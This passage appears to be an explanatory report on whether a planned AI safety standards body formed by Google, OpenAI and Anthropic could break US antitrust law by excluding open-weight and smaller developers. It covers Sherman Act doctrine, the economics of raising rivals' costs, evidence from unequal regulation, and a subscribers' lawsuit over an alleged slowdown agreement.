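# When AI safety standards set by leading labs could be challenged as excluding open-weight and smaller developers

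## The planned common standards and the antitrust rules they meet

AI safety standards set out how a developer must test an AI model, when it may release the model and whom it may serve. Antitrust law bars firms from suppressing competition, and its main statute in the United States is the Sherman Act of 1890. It becomes relevant to safety standards when competitors write them. In 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies with the most capable models (the "leading labs"), began planning a private standards body through which they would agree on safety requirements for such models.

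Some of their competitors object. A developer that lets anyone download its model cannot obey a rule that requires it to control who uses the model, and a small developer may not be able to afford expensive tests. A single requirement can therefore both reduce a real hazard and remove a rival. US courts have long experience with that problem in other industries, but very little with AI.

### Open and closed weights

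An AI model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer sets through training. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and sells access to the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Journalists often call open-weight models "open-source", but strictly, that term also covers the training code and information about the training data, which many developers do not release.

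Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them, see what people do with them or stop someone from retraining the model to remove its safeguards. Experts disagree about how much danger this adds. The same loss of control attracts smaller companies. They can start from a finished model instead of paying to train one, adapt it to a specialist task and run it on their own machines, where customers' data stays private and no supplier can raise the price or cut off the service. Losing access is a practical worry, since the US government temporarily shut foreign nationals out of Anthropic's latest models in June 2026 (Nichols, 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*).

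Well-known companies that publish their models' weights include the Chinese developers of DeepSeek and Kimi, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. Their reasons are partly commercial. Cohere, for example, sells mainly to large organisations, but its co-founder Nick Frosst has said that open releases help its models reach ordinary consumers.

Two of the three labs behind the planned standards body have publicly supported open-weight models. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, published a letter in support of such models that drew more than 50 signatures within days. Nichols lists OpenAI and Google among the signers and Anthropic as the one major exception. The two labs' support would make it harder to prove that the group set out to eliminate open-weight models, though signing a letter requires little of a company.

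### How the plan arose

Company executives had already proposed at the G7 summit in June 2026 that governments share some oversight duties with them through a common standards framework. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged G7 leaders to agree, on condition that government and civil society joined the process.

The present plan goes back to 14 July, when Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The essay proposes a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US brokers with industry funding, under the supervision of a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

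Under the proposal, the standards body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". At first, developers would voluntarily share these models up to 30 days before release so that they could be tested for signs of deception and for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Once the testing had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the US market. The rules could apply to open and closed models from any country. Models below the frontier, "say from startups or academia", would be exempt.

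That exemption protects small developers only while they stay behind. A company that catches up becomes subject to all the duties just as it begins to threaten the leaders, which is also when its models could do the most damage. Much would then depend on who runs the tests. Hassabis wants a board with a majority of independent members, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

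Within a week, the idea's backers included Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (Fortune, 2026). Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. The federal route then stalled. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by the US outlet The Information, attributes this to public opposition from Huang and from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). According to 李, the White House told the three labs to agree among themselves before the government did anything more.

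Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on an idea that came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

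### What the Standards Authority for Frontier AI would do

The planned body is tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. 李 gives the fullest account of its tasks. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and certify independent auditors. It would also spell out how the labs should carry out safety promises they have already made. It has not been decided whether SAFA would run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this work, but some members of the working group doubt that the center has the resources to keep up.

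Many details that matter for antitrust are still undecided. 信報's *AI風險丨谷歌OpenAI和Anthropic傳成立安全標準機構* describes the standards as voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers. Membership and the definition of a frontier model, which SAFA would write itself, are also undecided. 李 reports that the planners do not expect to include Meta and many open-weight developers in the first round of assessments, though these developers could be included later if one of their models reached the threshold. Some people in the industry fear that they would then face standards they had no part in writing.

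The choice of advisers could affect how independent those standards look. Paul Christiano, reportedly a candidate for scientific adviser, sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, although the planners had not yet approached everyone on their list. There appears to be no public coverage, up to early December 2026, of a launch, a charter or a list of members.

### The labs' reasons and the "cartel" objection

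The labs argue for common rules because of AI's dangers and the speed of its development. Hassabis argues that competition is pushing the technology ahead faster than anyone understands it. He told Axios that within 18 months, open-source models beyond any government's control could have serious cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities, and stressed that the labs' own future models would bring risks too. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the lab leaders agreed that rules should cover only the small class of models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and that the United States should set the terms. They differ on who should have final authority. Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release from the first day, which would give competitors less say in the decision.

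Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, made the best-known objection two days before OpenAI's confirmation. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* he accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. He argues that the dominant labs are using fear to get competition rules relaxed, and he calls the result a cartel. He cites two precedents. In 1975 the SEC needed reliable bond ratings and gave official status to three rating firms, but it never published criteria for how others could earn that status. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top grades to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. In 1985 European carmakers sought an antitrust waiver, arguing that they needed control over who sold and serviced their cars because cars were complex, safety-critical machines.

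The case of the rating firms is a fair warning about SAFA's plan to certify auditors, because a short list of approved evaluators can last for decades. It is weaker evidence about the labs, because a regulator limited that list and the rating firms did not compete with the companies they graded. The carmakers' case is more like that of the labs, since the carmakers used safety as a reason to control who else could trade.

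In antitrust, "cartel" means competitors who agree on prices or output, but Gomez's complaint is largely about exclusion, or shutting out other firms. A slowdown coordinated among the labs, which Hassabis's essay allows for, would be closer to a cartel in this sense, and chatbot subscribers have already sued over an alleged pact of that kind.

Both sides have money at stake. Cohere sells models in competition with the labs and publishes some of its weights. The labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial edge. Stokel-Walker (2026) raised this conflict of interest in November in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, doubts that such fierce competitors could hold together as a group. A court would give more weight to the standard's effect on competition than to who gains from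 it.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Because almost every contract restrains somebody's trade, the Supreme Court has read the section since 1911 to ban only unreasonable restraints. The section applies only to agreements between two or more independent parties.

Section 2 covers a single firm that monopolises a market or tries to, and firms that conspire to do so. Being large is lawful. The plaintiff has to show that the firm has monopoly power, the power to control prices or exclude competitors, and that it won or kept that power by shutting rivals out rather than by offering a better product. Three labs that compete for the same customers fit this section poorly, because courts usually look for one firm with a monopoly. Section 1 is the more natural basis for challenging a common standard. The Justice Department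 can sue under either section, and so can a company that loses business because competition has suffered. A private plaintiff that wins recovers three times its loss.

Courts judge agreements under section 1 in two main ways. The per se rule makes some agreements illegal outright, including price fixing, bid rigging and the division of customers or territories between competitors. Fair prices and good motives are no defense. The rule sometimes covers group boycotts, in which firms agree not to deal with a competitor, supplier or customer. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to apply it to a buying cooperative that had expelled a member, because nobody had shown that the cooperative held market power or controlled something its competitors needed.

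Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the justifications. Suppose that SAFA certified so few auditors that a small developer had to wait a year for a test its business customers insisted on. The developer would first have to define the market and show substantial harm to competition there, not just to its own sales. It could point to higher prices, lower output or worse products, or show that the labs had market power and explain how the shortage of auditors harmed competition.

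If the developer showed substantial harm to competition, the labs would have to explain how the standard benefits competition. They might argue that buyers cannot judge a model's safety for themselves and will trust only a certificate from a highly qualified auditor. The developer could then propose a less restrictive alternative, one that achieves substantially the same aim with less harm to competition, such as a published list of qualifications that any auditor could try to meet. If the case is still undecided, the court weighs the harm against the benefit, but few cases get that far. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court cited a survey in which plaintiffs had lost nearly all rule-of-reason cases over some 45 years because they failed to show substantial harm at the start.

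Courts usually give safety standards this longer examination, even though a standard is in effect an agreement among competitors that some products are unacceptable. Standards can also make products compatible, save buyers from checking quality themselves and keep dangerous goods off the market, so a court cannot assume that they do more harm than good. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court said this more lenient treatment depends on expert judgment and on procedures that keep members with a financial interest from biasing the result.

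The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 requires courts to apply the rule of reason to standards organisations that have open participation, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. The Act covers the organisation but not the companies that take part in it. A SAFA run by three labs might not qualify. Courts would probably apply the rule of reason to genuine safety requirements anyway, but not to a price agreement reached at a standards meeting.

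The lack of government oversight also makes antitrust immunity less likely. FINRA's rules generally need the SEC's approval, and courts have sometimes held that such close supervision displaces antitrust law. Informal encouragement from the White House offers much less protection. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge and tacit approval of the oil companies' scheme gave the companies no immunity.

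### A sample standard

No SAFA requirements have been published, so this report applies the legal tests to the invented sample standard below. The example assumes that the leading labs adopt four requirements together through a standards body in which they hold most of the votes.

- (a) If a model scores above a set level on tests of dangerous capability, its developer must keep the weights closed.
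- (b) Before release, the developer must put the model through a fixed set of outside evaluations and pay for them.
- (c) These duties begin at a compute threshold, an amount of training computation counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that a computer performs.
- (d) Only customers whose identity and purpose the developer has verified may use the model.

Requirement (b) is the closest to what the labs are reportedly planning. Requirement (a) goes further than the proposal in Hassabis's essay, which would test open models without forbidding them. Requirement (c) also departs from that proposal, which would identify frontier models by their test results rather than by the computation that went into them. Requirement (d) has a recent parallel in OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the company at first restricted to partners vetted by the government, according to Axios.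 Requirement (d) could also have the effect of (a) without mentioning weights, because a developer who publishes a model cannot verify everyone who later gets a copy.

The sample does not specify whether cloud providers and large customers insist on compliance. If nobody does, a developer can ignore the standard and keep selling, but it could lose most of its market if all the major cloud providers refuse to host models without a certificate.

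## Raising rivals' costs: the theory and the evidence for it

All four requirements in the sample standard apply to every developer, including the labs that wrote them. Those labs could still benefit through what economists call raising rivals' costs, in which a firm gains profit or market power by making its competitors' production or sales more expensive. This can be profitable even when the firm's own costs increase, provided that its competitors are hurt more or that some of them leave the market.

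### How it differs from predatory pricing

The older theory of exclusion is predatory pricing. A firm cuts its price below cost until a competitor leaves the market, then raises the price and recovers its losses. Many economists doubt that firms often do this. A large firm loses money faster than its smaller competitor because it sells more at the low price. The later profits are also uncertain, since new competitors may enter once the price goes up.

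Salop and Scheffman (1983) argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, a paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, that a firm can benefit from raising its competitors' costs. When a competitor's costs rise, it soon produces less, so the firm can raise its price or market share straight away. The competitor does not have to leave the market, and the firm does not need large cash reserves. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude competitors while costing the firm behind it almost nothing.

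Predatory pricing gives customers low prices at first, so courts have to weigh an immediate benefit against a later harm, and they usually start by comparing the firm's price with its costs. Raising rivals' costs often gives customers no early benefit, because higher costs tend to raise prices from the start. Courts would also learn little from comparing price with cost if a lab made testing more expensive for its competitors, because the lab could keep its own prices well above cost throughout.

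Ordinary competition also hurts competitors. A developer that releases a faster or cheaper model takes customers from its rivals by offering something better. A firm that only raises its rivals' costs makes their products worse or more expensive without improving its own. A safety standard is hard to classify because it can improve a firm's own product and raise its rivals' costs at the same time.

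### When the strategy pays

Salop and Scheffman's model has one large firm and a "fringe" of competitors, each too small to affect the market price. When the fringe firms' costs rise, they supply less at any given price. More customers then turn to the large firm, which can charge more for the same output. The large firm profits if, at its original output, the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost does. It may gain more by then adjusting its output.

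Salop and Scheffman (1986), in *Cost-Raising Strategies*, set this condition out in calculus. With straight-line supply and demand it comes to:

Δp = w / (d + s) > ΔAC

Here Δp is the price increase that leaves the large firm's sales unchanged, and w is the quantity that the small firms withdraw at the old price. For each dollar the price rises, buyers purchase d fewer units and the small firms supply s more. ΔAC is the increase in the large firm's average cost.

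Suppose a new standard leads the small firms to withdraw 10 million units, and each $1 increase in price would cut purchases by 60 million units and bring back 40 million units from the small firms. The price then rises by 10/(60 + 40), or $0.10, and the large firm gains if the standard adds less than $0.10 to its own average cost. The strategy works poorly when buyers can easily do without the product, because even a small price increase then cuts purchases sharply, so the price hardly rises.

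Raising rivals' costs does not always harm customers or the rivals. Salop and Scheffman show that the price can fall if the standard leaves the small firms more responsive to price and the large firm earns more by charging less. In other cases the price rises by more than the small firms' average costs, so their profits rise along with the large firm's, which Salop and Scheffman note looks more like collusion than predation. Total welfare can also improve if production moves from an expensive producer to a cheaper one. A developer therefore cannot prove harm to competition just by proving that a standard increased its costs.

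### The coal wage agreement

The best-known example comes from coal mining. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1965, the trustees of a miners' welfare fund had sued the partners in a coal company for royalties due under a 1950 national wage agreement. The partners replied that the United Mine Workers and the large coal operators had conspired to eliminate small companies and so end overproduction. They alleged that the union had agreed to impose the 1950 terms on every company, whether or not it could afford them.

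The appeals court's opinion in *Pennington v. United Mine Workers of America* describes a supposed deal between the large companies and the union. The companies would not protest wage increases as long as they could cover them through higher productivity. In return, the union would help finance machinery for the companies' mines and refuse special terms to small operators in Kentucky and Tennessee, whatever their local conditions or coal seams.

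The economist Oliver Williamson analysed the case in 1968 and argued, in Salop and Scheffman's summary, that an industry-wide wage increase cost the small mines more than the large ones because the small mines relied more on labour and less on machines. For example, suppose a mechanised mine needs half an hour of labour to produce a ton of coal and a small mine needs two hours. A wage increase of $1 an hour adds $0.50 to the cost of a ton at the mechanised mine and $2 at the small one. If the market price rises by $1.20 a ton, the mechanised mine gains $0.70 on each ton and the small mine loses $0.80.

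The partners also accused the large operators of a price-cutting campaign. That would fit Salop and Scheffman's suspicion that firms seldom rely on below-cost prices alone to drive out competitors.

The jury found against the union. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a union loses its exemption from antitrust law when it agrees with one group of employers to impose a wage scale on others. It still overturned the verdict, because the trial judge had let the jury find a conspiracy solely from efforts to influence the government. The union and the operators had sought a high minimum wage from the Secretary of Labor and had urged the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, to buy less of the coal exempt from that minimum. The Court ruled that competitors may lobby officials together even if they intend to eliminate competition. It sent the case back without deciding whether the alleged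 wage agreement existed.

Under the ruling on lobbying, the labs could lawfully lobby Congress to require expensive tests, even though small developers would face the same costs. The ruling does not protect a private agreement to require the tests.

### From higher costs to power over price

Krattenmaker and Salop's *Anticompetitive Exclusion* (1986) turned the economic theory into two questions for courts. Does a firm's conduct unavoidably and significantly increase its competitors' costs? If so, does the increase allow the firm to charge more than the competitive price? The increase must be unavoidable because a competitor that can cheaply switch to another supplier has lost little.

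*Klor's v. Broadway-Hale* (1959) shows that conduct can raise a rival's costs without necessarily raising prices. Klor's, an appliance shop, complained that manufacturers and distributors had conspired with a competing shop to refuse it goods or supply it only on bad terms. Such treatment would clearly increase a shop's costs, but Salop and Scheffman observe that retail prices could have risen only if Klor's had been a significant competitor. The Supreme Court still accepted the complaint as a group boycott. Krattenmaker and Salop would normally ask about power over price as well, but they allow that this question may be unnecessary when a buyer organises a conspiracy among suppliers, which is roughly what Klor's alleged.

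Krattenmaker and Salop wrote mainly about contracts between a firm and its suppliers. Their shorter *Exclusion and Antitrust* gives the example of the aluminium producer Alcoa, which allegedly signed contracts in 1914 that barred electric utilities from supplying competing producers. A standard written by the labs is an agreement among competitors, which courts often treat more strictly. The two questions are still a good guide to its economic effects.

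Small AI developers would probably find it easier to show that a standard raises their costs than that it gives the labs power over price. Salop and Scheffman's model has one large firm, whereas the three labs compete for many of the same customers. If a small developer leaves the market and each lab tries to win its customers, that competition may push the price back down. Meta and the Chinese developers could also hold prices down, unless the standard shuts them out too.

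### A worked example with a fixed testing cost

Requirement (b) of the sample standard makes developers pay for outside evaluations. Suppose these cost every developer $5 million a year, an invented figure (a later section covers actual costs). Suppose also that a leading lab sells 500 million units a year and a smaller competitor sells 25 million, where a unit is a fixed amount of text that a developer's model processes.

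| | Leading lab | Smaller competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of evaluations | $5 million | $5 million |
| Units sold | 500 million | 25 million |
| Cost per unit | $0.01 | $0.20 |

If competitors leave the market and the price rises by $0.10, the lab gains $0.09 per unit, or $45 million a year if its sales stay the same.

The lab gains only if competitors leave the market or release less. The $5 million is a fixed cost, so a developer pays the same amount however much it sells. Serving one more customer costs no more than before, and a developer that stays in the market has no new reason to raise its price. If all the developers stay and offer as much as before, the price does not change and the lab is $5 million poorer. The coal wage, by contrast, added to the cost of every ton, so the price could rise even if no mine closed.

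The smaller developer can cover the bill and stay in business if it earns at least $0.20 on each unit after its other costs. If each new model needs its own evaluations, the developer might also stay in business but release fewer models.

Even if the other developer leaves, the price may rise very little. Suppose it and the lab are the only sellers, the price is $1, and buyers purchase about 2 percent less for each 1 percent increase in price. If the lab keeps its output constant, losing the other developer's 25 million units raises the price by about $0.025, and the lab gains $0.015 a unit. About four competitors of that size would have to leave for the price to rise by $0.10. If other developers quickly replaced the missing units, the lab would lose money on the strategy.

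The theory does not require the lab to have a scale advantage. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) shows that a firm can profit from an increase in fixed costs even when its own rise as much as its competitors'. In a simple illustration, identical firms choose how much to produce, and demand falls linearly as the price rises. Before fixed costs, a firm might earn $36 million alone, $16 million with one competitor, $9 million with two and $5.76 million with three.

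If each firm has fixed costs of $6 million, the market can support three firms, each making a profit of $3 million. One of them then gets fixed costs raised to $9 million for every firm. Three firms can now only break even, so one leaves, and the remaining two make $7 million each. The firm that raised the costs pays $3 million more itself, but its profit is $4 million higher. The strategy works because each exit raises the remaining firms' profits by more than the previous exit did.

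In this case nothing about the firms themselves determines which one leaves. Hviid and Olczak argue that the others would expect the firm that raised the costs to stay, since it would otherwise have had no reason to raise them. They also find that the firm that stays can be less efficient than the one it drives out, as long as the gap in efficiency is not too great. Among AI developers, the difference in size makes it more obvious which firm would leave.

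Hviid and Olczak advise regulators to be alert when companies argue for rules that seem to go against their own interests. The advice is sensible, but a lab's support for such rules is weak evidence that it plans to exclude anyone, because a lab that sincerely feared a catastrophe would ask for the same rules.

### When the weights are free

Many developers of open-weight models let people download them for free, so these developers have no price to raise, and more downloads don't bring in more money. They have to pay for the evaluations from other business, such as hosting their models or adapting them for large customers. If that business is too small, they may publish fewer models or keep them too weak for the standard to apply.

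Users could be harmed if developers stopped publishing free open-weight models, even if no seller changed its price. Suppose a company runs a downloaded model on its own machines at a computing cost of $0.30 a unit, and the cheapest comparable closed-weight model costs $0.50. If developers stop publishing such downloadable models, the company will eventually pay $0.20 more a unit. It may also lose privacy and the freedom to adapt the model. Customers of closed-weight models could be worse off too, because a free alternative limits what the labs can charge them.

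Most of this harm would take time to appear, because users could keep running the models they had already downloaded until these fell too far behind. A court that looked only at the first few months might therefore find no effect. The effect on the labs' prices could also remain small if most of their customers never considered open-weight models good enough.

### Evidence from unequal regulation

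Nobody has yet been able to measure the effects of a private safety standard for frontier AI. The closest evidence comes from government rules that cost some firms more than others. In theory, large firms do not always gain from such rules. The economist Peter Pashigian pointed out that large plants may comply with environmental rules more efficiently, but that small plants may benefit if inspectors visit them less often.

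Bartel and Thomas (1985), in *Predation through Regulation*, examined US workplace-safety and environmental rules. Both compliance costs and enforcement seemed to favour large firms. They cite earlier research that found compliance costs fell more heavily on small firms, and that small mines closed after the government enforced a 1969 safety law. They also found that safety inspectors had checked small firms more intensively per worker, although most of that difference had disappeared by 1978.

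Bartel and Thomas compared manufacturing industries between 1974 and 1978 to see who gained or lost from regulation. They measured the burden of regulation by safety fines and spending on pollution control, then estimated how its effect on wages and profits varied with plant size, union membership and location. Heavier regulation was associated with lower profits on average, but highly unionised industries and those concentrated in the Northeast and Midwest did better, and some appeared to gain. The effect on profits was more favourable in the most unionised industry than in the least unionised, by 12.8 percent of the average return.

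Plant size is the most relevant of these differences to AI, but the results for it were weaker. Profits improved with size only up to plants of about 205 workers. For an industry with average union membership and location, the estimated effect of regulation on profits was negative at every size that Bartel and Thomas report. But workers in industries with large plants earned more where regulation was heavier. Bartel and Thomas suggest that these workers may have captured most of the gains, or that the profit data were poor.

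The study also compares whole industries, so even with better profit data it could not show a particular large firm gaining at the expense of a small competitor. Bartel and Thomas did not test whether the rules' benefits to workers and the public exceeded their costs, and they acknowledge that their case for calling the rules predatory is incomplete without such a test.

Studies of a single industry avoid some of these problems, and several have examined the US limit on cotton dust, which causes the lung disease byssinosis. The limit took effect in 1980. *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation* (Maloney and McCormick, 1982) examined the share prices of fourteen textile firms over twelve months. The shares should have risen if investors expected the rule to hurt weaker competitors more than these firms. The study found unusually high returns for makers of both cotton and synthetic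 textiles, according to *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation* (Feroz, Haag and Raab, 1995).

Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986), in *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. From daily share prices around seventeen events in the rule's history, their best estimate was that cotton firms lost about 23 percent of their market value, and they found no advantage for the larger ones. This study deserves more weight because daily prices give a better chance of separating the rule's effect from other news than monthly returns do. Its result is still uncertain, since no single event had a clear effect and the combined evidence was also consistent with no loss.

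Feroz and colleagues used company accounts from 1974 to 1991, instead of share prices, to measure how much revenue textile and clothing firms produced from their assets, equity and spending, adjusting for growing imports. Surviving firms became more efficient after the Supreme Court upheld the dust rule in 1981, and large firms scored better than small ones. Feroz and colleagues concluded that small firms bore more of the burden. However, the number of firms fell throughout the period, and large firms may have been more efficient for reasons unrelated to the rule.

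Research on the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, gives a more recent example. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked more than 27,000 websites' use of outside suppliers for services such as advertising and analytics. In the week after enforcement began in May 2018, websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15 percent for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17 percent, which mostly benefited Google and Facebook. By the end of 2018 both changes had disappeared overall, though not among advertising suppliers.

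Here the smaller suppliers lost ground because their customers dropped them, regardless of whether their own costs rose. Something similar could happen to small AI developers if cloud providers or business customers decided it was safer to deal only with well-known labs. The rebound is a reason not to judge a standard by its effects in the first weeks.

The evidence in these studies that rules can burden small firms disproportionately is stronger than the evidence that large firms profit as a result. The studies also concern rules that governments imposed. Labs that write their own standard would have more control over which costs it creates.

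### Does competition itself raise rivals' costs?

The main objection to the theory is that almost any improvement in quality raises rivals' costs. If one lab develops a better way to stop its model from helping with cyberattacks, the others may have to spend money to keep up. Salop and Scheffman include advertising and research races among the ways to raise rivals' costs. A law against everything on their list would discourage much of what makes competition useful.

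The law professor Wesley Liebeler criticised Krattenmaker and Salop's proposal soon after they published it. He noted that courts had only recently begun to require plaintiffs to show harm to competition, after years of letting them win by showing harm to themselves. He argued that competitors will always complain when someone makes business harder for them, and that courts could easily mistake a good product for unfair conduct.

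Krattenmaker and Salop agree that harm to competitors is not enough, so they normally require power over price too. They expect few claims to pass both parts of their test. A higher price is not enough either, because customers may be getting a better product. Salop and Scheffman accept that customers can be better off when a strategy makes them value the product more.

Improving a product also differs from requiring everyone else to match the improvement. When one lab improves its safeguards, a small developer can still sell a cheaper model to customers who do not need them. If the labs make the same safeguards a condition of access to the major cloud providers, those customers lose the cheaper option, and the labs no longer have to persuade anyone that the improvement is worth its price.

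This reply works less well for safety than for most kinds of quality. A customer may be happy with a cheap model that also helps someone else attack a hospital's computers. The people harmed never bought the model, so its popularity is weak evidence that it should be on sale. Salop and Scheffman give effects outside the market a separate term in their equations and mostly set it aside. For a safety standard, that term could be the most important one. Two evaluations that each cost $5 million would put the same pressure on a small developer, but an evaluation would benefit the public only if it detected a real hazard.

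## Agreement among rivals and a lab's own policy

A requirement that raises rivals' costs and lets the labs charge more violates section 1 of the Sherman Act only if independent parties agreed to it. Section 1 therefore does not apply if Anthropic decides on its own to keep its weights closed, even if one of its aims is to stop smaller developers from building on its models. A competitor is unlikely to succeed under section 2 either, since courts rarely order even a monopolist to share its product.

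Section 1 does apply if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agree that every developer of a highly capable model must keep its weights closed. Each lab gives up its freedom to publish its weights, and together they set a condition for companies that had no say in it. The rule may still be lawful, but a court can examine its effects. Most of what a standards body does falls between a single lab's own policy and an agreement like this one.

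### Similar policies without an agreement

Competitors often behave alike without agreeing to. The leading case on how to distinguish such behavior from an agreement is *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2007. Congress had required the regional telephone companies to let new competitors use their networks. Customers sued, alleging that the companies had conspired to obstruct the newcomers with overcharges and poor connections, and to stay out of one another's regions. The complaint described the companies' behavior but gave no independent facts showing that they had agreed to it.

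The Court ruled that the suit could not go forward. Each company had its own obvious reason to resist sharing its network, so the companies would likely have acted similarly even without a conspiracy. A plaintiff must allege facts that make an agreement plausible before it can make the defendants conduct an expensive search of their internal documents.

A developer that complained about closed weights would run into the same problem. Each lab earns money by selling access to its models, and competitors could run published weights without paying for them. Each lab may also worry independently about misuse. If all three keep their best models closed, that is very weak evidence that they agreed to do so.

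The developer would need to allege conduct that self-interest does not explain. Google and OpenAI have both published the weights of some smaller models. Suppose both cancelled planned releases in the same week, shortly after a meeting about closed weights, and neither could give a separate reason. *Twombly* mentions sudden, simultaneous changes with no other apparent reason as conduct that could suggest an agreement. A court would probably let that complaint proceed, but the developer would still have to prove the agreement.

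### Public statements and the subscribers' lawsuit

Executives can publicly call for a common standard without agreeing to adopt one, but competitors can also reach an agreement in public. Four chatbot subscribers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI did so in September 2026, agreeing to slow the improvement of their models. The subscribers sued the companies in a federal court in California on 18 September, in *Buist v. Anthropic*. They want triple damages, an order against the alleged agreement and permission to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

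The complaint treats Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, as the offer in the alleged agreement. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the complaint quotes Amodei's argument that coordination would let the labs slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Within about an hour, Musk wrote that Amodei was right. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then agreed on the need "to pace the frontier", and Hassabis connected the essay to his own plan for a standards body. The complaint also alleges that company representatives had been meeting in a working group since July.

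Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The complaint does not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake, but it does use Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. This is weak evidence, since a careful company would ask about the legal limits before doing anything.

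Altman's reply could cause the companies more trouble, because the complaint alleges that he also committed OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan. Agreeing with a competitor's opinion is lawful, but promising the competitor to act on it may not be. Much may depend on whether the court reads these posts as opinions or promises. OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google, which shows that the three were in contact. However, that work was about standards, and it is unclear whether SpaceXAI took part.

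The subscribers argue that they pay the same price for models that improve more slowly than they would under competition, which the complaint calls a "quality-adjusted overcharge". They concede that the alleged agreement is too recent to have affected any products. That will make damages hard to calculate, although a court can stop an unlawful agreement before it causes harm. When Levine updated the account on 3 October, none of the companies had responded and the court had not certified a class. Responses were due in mid-October, and the court had scheduled its first case conference for 23 December.

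According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the subscribers object to competitors agreeing privately to slow down, but not to a company slowing down on its own or asking the government for regulation.

An excluded developer would have a different complaint. If the four companies slowed down, Cohere and Mistral would probably gain customers. A private plaintiff must show antitrust injury, a loss caused by reduced competition. In *Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986), the Supreme Court explained that a company cannot recover damages for a conspiracy among its competitors to raise their prices, because it stands to gain from the higher prices. A developer would need to show that the labs had made it harder for that developer to compete.

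Courts would probably also apply different tests. An agreement to develop fewer or weaker products resembles the output limits that courts usually condemn under the per se rule, but they normally judge a safety standard under the rule of reason, so the developer's case is harder in that respect. However, if the labs adopted a written standard, the developer would have much less trouble proving that an agreement exists, which is the subscribers' main difficulty. No developer has yet had a SAFA requirement to challenge.

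### From a recommendation to a boycott

SAFA could begin by publishing non-binding advice. In *Schachar v. American Academy of Ophthalmology* (1989), eye surgeons sued a professional association that had called a new operation for short-sightedness experimental. A federal appeals court ruled against the surgeons because the association had neither required its members to stop performing the operation nor punished those who continued. If SAFA only advised developers not to publish the weights of their most capable models, its members would have a similar defence. An open-weight developer might still lose some customers because of the advice, but those customers would be making their own decisions.

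SAFA could instead make closed weights a condition of membership. The labs might then argue that SAFA is a separate organisation and that its rules are its own decisions. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *American Needle v. NFL* (2010). The National Football League's teams each owned their logos but licensed them through a joint company. American Needle had made hats under one of these licences for years. In 2000 the teams voted to allow exclusive licences, and the joint company gave Reebok a ten-year one for headwear.

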